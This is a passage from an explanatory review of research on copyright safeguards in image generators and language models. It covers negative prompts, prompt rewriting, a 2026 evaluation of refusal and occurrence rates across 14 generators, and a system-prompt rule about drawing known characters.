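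People who knew the characters judged the pictures, and the table gives the share they considered copies. "Keywords" means the prompt described the character without naming it, which is a basic form of rewriting. Every negative prompt was the character's name.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name and chain of thought | 38% | 80% | 62% |
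| Name and task instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Name, with negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Name and task instruction, with negative prompt | 0% | 8% | 18% |
| Keywords, with negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Keywords and chain of thought, with negative prompt | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Keywords and task instruction, with negative prompt | 0% | 4% | 4% |

On its own, the task instruction worked very well on Stable Diffusion 2 and hardly at all on the other two models. Sarna and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have memorised the characters more strongly. Another likely reason is that they tried several wordings of the instruction and chose the one that worked best on Stable Diffusion 2 in the same kind of test. With 50 characters, a difference of two percentage points in the table is one picture.

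These generators turn the whole prompt into numbers that influence the picture at every step, rather than following instructions as a chat model does. They never stop to check the result, so they can't carry out the last step of the chain-of-thought prompt. The task instruction probably works, as Sarna and colleagues suspect, because asking for new colours and strange clothes describes a different picture. That can be enough for characters people recognise by their costume, such as Spider-Man, but Pikachu was still recognisable in new clothes.

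To measure whether the pictures still suited the prompt, Sarna and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each picture and the character's keywords. Adding either kind of instruction mostly changed this relevance score by less than 5%, and by about 10% at worst. In one comparison, adding a negative prompt lowered the score by about 15%, and for a few characters it left only the background. But the score is biased against pictures that successfully avoid the character. Batman's keywords include "cowl" and "bat-symbol", for example, so a picture without Batman scores lower. A study by He and colleagues avoided most of this problem by scoring only general traits.

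Users of a closed generator often can't set a negative prompt, so Liu and colleagues tried adding "without" and the name of the work to the end of DALL·E 3 prompts. CopyJudge's average score, where 1 is the most similar, fell only from 0.78 to 0.71 for cartoon characters and from 0.70 to 0.69 for artworks. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts using CopyJudge's explanations, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.43. Because CopyJudge both guided the rewriting and scored the results, some of that improvement may come from fitting the prompts to CopyJudge's scoring.

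### Current generators

The largest recent test of image generators comes from Sony, which itself owns many characters. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 widely used generators in March 2026, 11 of them closed commercial services. They chose 201 celebrities, company logos and characters from comics, cartoons and video games, and wrote nine prompts for each, three that named the subject and six that only described its appearance.

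Each prompt could end in a refusal, a picture without the subject or a picture with it, and a vision-language model sorted the pictures. Hoag and colleagues calculated two rates:

refusal rate = refused prompts ÷ all prompts

occurrence rate = pictures with recognisable protected content ÷ all prompts

Neither figure can be interpreted without the other. A low occurrence rate could mean that the service refuses many requests or that it draws something else, and a service that refused every request would have a perfect score but be useless.

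All 11 commercial services refused some prompts, but some refused far more than others. All 14 generators readily produced recognisable content. On average, the services refused requests for logos least often, and the generators produced recognisable logos more often than other content. The safeguards of 2026 are therefore patchy and depend heavily on what the user asks for.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary users get a protected character by accident. A language model wrote the descriptions after being told which character to describe, and few people looking for a generic hero would type 50 keywords about Superman's appearance. The prompts with names also stated each subject's category and origin, which may have made refusals more likely. The results may include some false alarms because vision-language models readily label a man with a cape as Superman.

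Language models can draw without an image generator, by writing code that a browser displays as a picture. Willison shows that Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers these drawings, telling Claude not to draw a known character, mascot or brand figure "at all". The prompt adds that a new pose, colour or style doesn't make the character original. Claude is supposed to judge what the finished picture "would add up to, not … what it names". This rule is meant to catch requests that a list of names would miss. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead.

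Claude is better placed to follow such a rule than a diffusion model, because it can recognise Sonic in the request before it draws anything. But when Willison tried the hedgehog request, Claude returned Anthropic's sample answer almost word for word, including the axolotl. This shows that Claude can repeat an example from its prompt, but it provides very little evidence about how Claude handles characters the prompt doesn't mention. A proper test would describe many other characters, along with harmless lookalikes such as an ordinary blue hedgehog, and measure how often Claude draws a character it should have recognised and how often it refuses a lookalike.
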